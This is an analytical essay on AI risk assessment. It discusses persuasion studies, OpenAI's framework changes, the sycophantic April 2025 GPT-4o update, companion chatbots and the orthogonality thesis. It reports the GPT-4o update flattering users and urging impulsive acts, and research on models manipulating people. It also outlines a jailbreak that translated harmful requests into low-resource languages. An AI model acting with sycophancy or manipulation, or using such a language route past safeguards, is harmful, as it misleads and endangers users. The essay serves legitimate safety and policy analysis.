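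The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant, according to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which reported a calculation error in the study. The original result had seemed to show that GPT-4 gained its advantage by tailoring its arguments.

A larger study suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Using participants' personal information added only about 0.4 points to a model's effect on their agreement, measured on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. The methods that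 made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied how chatbots influence voters in real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point of the vote for political advertising, though points on an opinion scale are not equivalent to shares of the vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*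 (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a real campaign.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked whether skilled people could be more persuasive than AI. They analysed 18,978 text conversations and compared each group with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

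| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
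| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

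So part of what looks like social skill is knowledge and fast writing, which narrow definitions of AGI already count. They don't explain all of it, since the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI raised it by 21 pence.

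These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how much it increased signing (0.05 and 0.18), though these correlations are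 rough because they rest on only 15 and 8 versions. Of eight strategies, emphasizing facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures. A safety test that measured only opinions could therefore underestimate a model's ability to get people to act.

### Would a threshold have caught it?

OpenAI's 2023 framework might have blocked the release of a model that beats champion debaters in conversation. It ruled out releasing a model rated "high" for persuasion, which meant being about as persuasive as a nationwide campaign or a top advertising agency. The debating model might not have reached that level, because persuading one person at a time isn't the same as running a campaign. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had reached "medium", the level below "high", before it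 dropped the category.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change at the time. He wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework, and that other companies' frameworks left it out too. He also rejected the approach of defending only against dangers that one can describe in detail. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

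Thresholds based on computing power are a poor substitute for measuring social abilities such as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The difference came from training after the main run, which adds little to the total number of operations that these thresholds count.

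A small model can also be persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it moved opinions by about 6 points. When the researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a version of GPT-4o to pick the most persuasive, the effect rose to about 9 points. That matched the older GPT-4o, but the result depended on GPT-4o's selections as well as the small model's replies.

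OpenAI therefore stopped using a threshold for an ability that later proved considerable. But nobody has shown that a severe harm followed, and the number of people a campaign reaches limits the damage its persuasion can do. If a campaign got one voter in 50 to hold such a conversation, and each of them was still 1.9 points closer to its view months later, the average opinion of the electorate would have moved by 0.04 points. Repeated conversations, or a single conversation with a head of government, could do more.

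OpenAI dropped persuasion because of how it defined severe harm, and has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk in a separate framework, so a narrow concept of intelligence doesn't explain the omission well. Leaving out social skill has created a gap in one company's rules for releasing models, but the evidence doesn't show that it has caused a disaster or that assessors forgot about persuasion.

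### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update despite their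 doubts.

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published ten days earlier, would not have stopped the update. It covers new frontier models and smaller updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable by a large margin, whereas this update mainly changed the model's behavior. Flattery also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have helped either, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can move people towards a view it is told to promote. This model moved towards whatever view the user already held, so OpenAI needed a test of the model's disposition.

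This case passes the test for distortion more clearly than persuasion does. A real problem reached users, and a test for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. But OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so its idea of good behaviour was not too narrow. OpenAI failed to check for the problem, much as the school did in the bus driver example, and it also ignored a warning.

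Adding a social quality to the list could have made things worse. In several of the African studies, adults valued obedience and respect in a child, and a test that rewarded deference might have given the flattering model a high mark. The Americans who counted admitting mistakes as part of intelligence in 1981 had a more useful standard for this case, if it also covered pointing out other people's mistakes. Adding "social competence" would protect people only if the list specified the behaviour it meant.

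OpenAI did not report how many people the update harmed, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. If a change in behaviour seriously hurt one user in 100,000, a rate invented for illustration, it would hurt 5,000 people, which is within the range that OpenAI's framework calls severe. This update lasted only a few days, but the calculation shows how harm spread over many private conversations can grow as large as the harm from a catastrophe without being as visible.

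### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, raise a similar problem over a longer period. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. Her allegations do not establish what caused his death.

Broader evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In a four-week trial of 981 people published in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that participants who used a chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more.

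No threshold for frontier models would have caught this kind of harm from an AI companion. A companion can cause it without being good at chemistry or hacking, and can run on a model far below the computing-power thresholds set in law. California's SB 53 counts only large single incidents, while harm from companions would come one user at a time.

Defenders of the thresholds can say that this is what they intended, and that consumer protection and child safety laws are better suited to the problem. Since January 2026, a separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law took effect more than a year after the Florida lawsuit. Lawmakers may have been late to respond, or the delay may be due to the novelty of the product or the usual slowness of lawmaking.

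OpenAI's account of the flattering update gives some direct evidence of an omission. The company wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process, and that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. Leaving out social responsibility therefore seems more likely to have distorted risk assessment than leaving out social skill. The omission was clearest in the tests that companies ran before a launch, and it did not depend on how they defined AGI.

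### Starting from the harm

The main argument that leaving out social and moral competence does not distort risk assessment is that assessors can identify dangers without a theory of intelligence. Google DeepMind chose the dangers to cover in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro by working back from severe harms. This led it to include both cyberattacks and manipulation without having to decide whether skill at manipulation counts as intelligence.

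The approach can also work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results, and a broader definition of intelligence would have added nothing to the warning.

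A weakness of starting from the harm is that someone has to think of the harm first. People who admire technical ability may find it easier to imagine a brilliant hacker than a chatbot that agrees with a troubled teenager, so their concept of intelligence could plausibly influence which dangers they list. But Google's list includes manipulation, so a company using this method can still think of social dangers.

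Assessors can also test a model's conduct separately from its capability. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies, with more than 10,000 people, in which Google DeepMind separately measured how effectively models manipulated people and how often they tried to. The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. A single score for "social intelligence" would not have distinguished a model that can manipulate people from one that does so without being asked.

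### The orthogonality thesis

Including morality in the definition of intelligence could even make risk assessment worse because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. Some philosophers think a fully rational agent would have to care about morality. Bostrom replied that a system could lack whatever that kind of rationality requires and still be very good at achieving its goals.

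Suppose a law requires extra security for any system that averages at least 90% across eleven equally weighted domains, ten cognitive and one for moral conduct. Two hypothetical systems show how this rule could go wrong.

| | Average on the ten cognitive domains | Moral conduct | Average on all eleven | Extra security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96% | 20% | 89.1% | No |
| System B | 92% | 95% | 92.3% | Yes |

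System A is more capable and behaves much worse, but its poor behavior pulls its average below the threshold. The law would require extra security for the well-behaved system but not for the dangerous one. A rule that required 90% in every domain would have the same result. A developer could escape the law by making a model behave worse.

If the threshold used only the ten cognitive domains, both systems would cross it. The law could then base security rules on each system's conduct, with the strictest rules for System A. The example gives no reason to stop measuring morality, but it shows that good conduct should never be a condition for treating a system as powerful enough to regulate.

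The result also depends on what the moral domain measures. If it tested whether a system recognises the approved moral answer, System A might score 95% and cross the threshold, since models tend to do better on such tests as their general ability rises. Under Bostrom's thesis, such a system could fully understand morality and still ignore it.

A safety threshold has to work even if systems like A are rare, because one is enough to cause the harm. This answers the objection that the thesis concerns only what is possible, and that companies may make such systems rare by training their most able models to behave well.

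Geudens (2026) raises a different objection in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*. He argues that a system isn't generally intelligent unless it can re-examine its goals and recognise when one is destructive or not worth pursuing. On this view, System A may be an "alarmingly capable" idiot. Geudens may be right about the meaning of "general", but safety thresholds should cover exactly this kind of system. A law that applied only to systems meeting his definition would exclude the ones he fears most.

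### Which tests can stop a release?

People who want to keep ability and conduct separate have to show that tests of both affect decisions. At OpenAI in April 2025, the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users and direct harm. The company also tested for false claims and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to stop a launch.

A few days of cyber tests on Astra led to a public warning and stricter safeguards, whereas good user ratings outweighed testers' unease about GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair, because Astra came more than a year later, after OpenAI had changed its rules. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measurement. In 2026, it also paused a large training run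 while it gathered evidence about Astra's behaviour.

So the worry that separate tests would have less influence was justified in 2025 and is less clearly justified now. The remedy is to let a failed test of conduct block a release. Adding morality to the definition of AGI wouldn't do that, because a company could adopt the broader definition and still release a model that its testers had doubts about.

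Even people who take conduct seriously can plan less scrutiny for it than for ability. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tests of a system's mental faculties and the results, but they set out no such procedure for its propensities.

### Other countries and other languages

A narrow human baseline could distort risk assessment by leading assessors to compare AI with the wrong people or to test its effects on too few kinds of people.

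For persuasion, the choice of comparison group made little difference to the conclusion. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than each of the five groups, and its lead ranged from 4.1 points over coached debaters to 8.2 over ordinary members of the public. However, all of the conversations were in writing, and a canvasser speaking to people in person might do better.

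The audience matters more. Lin and his colleagues found an effect of about 10 points in Canada and Poland, more than double the largest effect in the American experiment. This may be because many Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, which would make the difference more political than cultural. Either way, a company that tested its chatbot only on Americans before their election would have seriously underestimated its effect elsewhere.

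Google DeepMind's researchers studied this problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. According to King, the AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. The study did not cover any country in Africa or Latin America.

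A more basic problem is that safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, and companies have had time to fix that particular weakness.

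More recent tests still show differences between languages. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with partners from countries including Japan, France and Kenya. They tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The reliability of AI graders varied too, so a company can't simply translate its English tests and have another model grade the answers.

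Testing in too few languages therefore meets the test for distortion fairly easily. An assessor who works only in English can miss a failure that a Kiswahili speaker would find in minutes. Running the same test in Kiswahili would reveal the failure, but broadening the definition of intelligence would not. A model that refuses in English to explain how to make a poison, but explains it in Kiswahili, has the necessary knowledge in both cases, and it might get full marks for moral reasoning on a test written in English.
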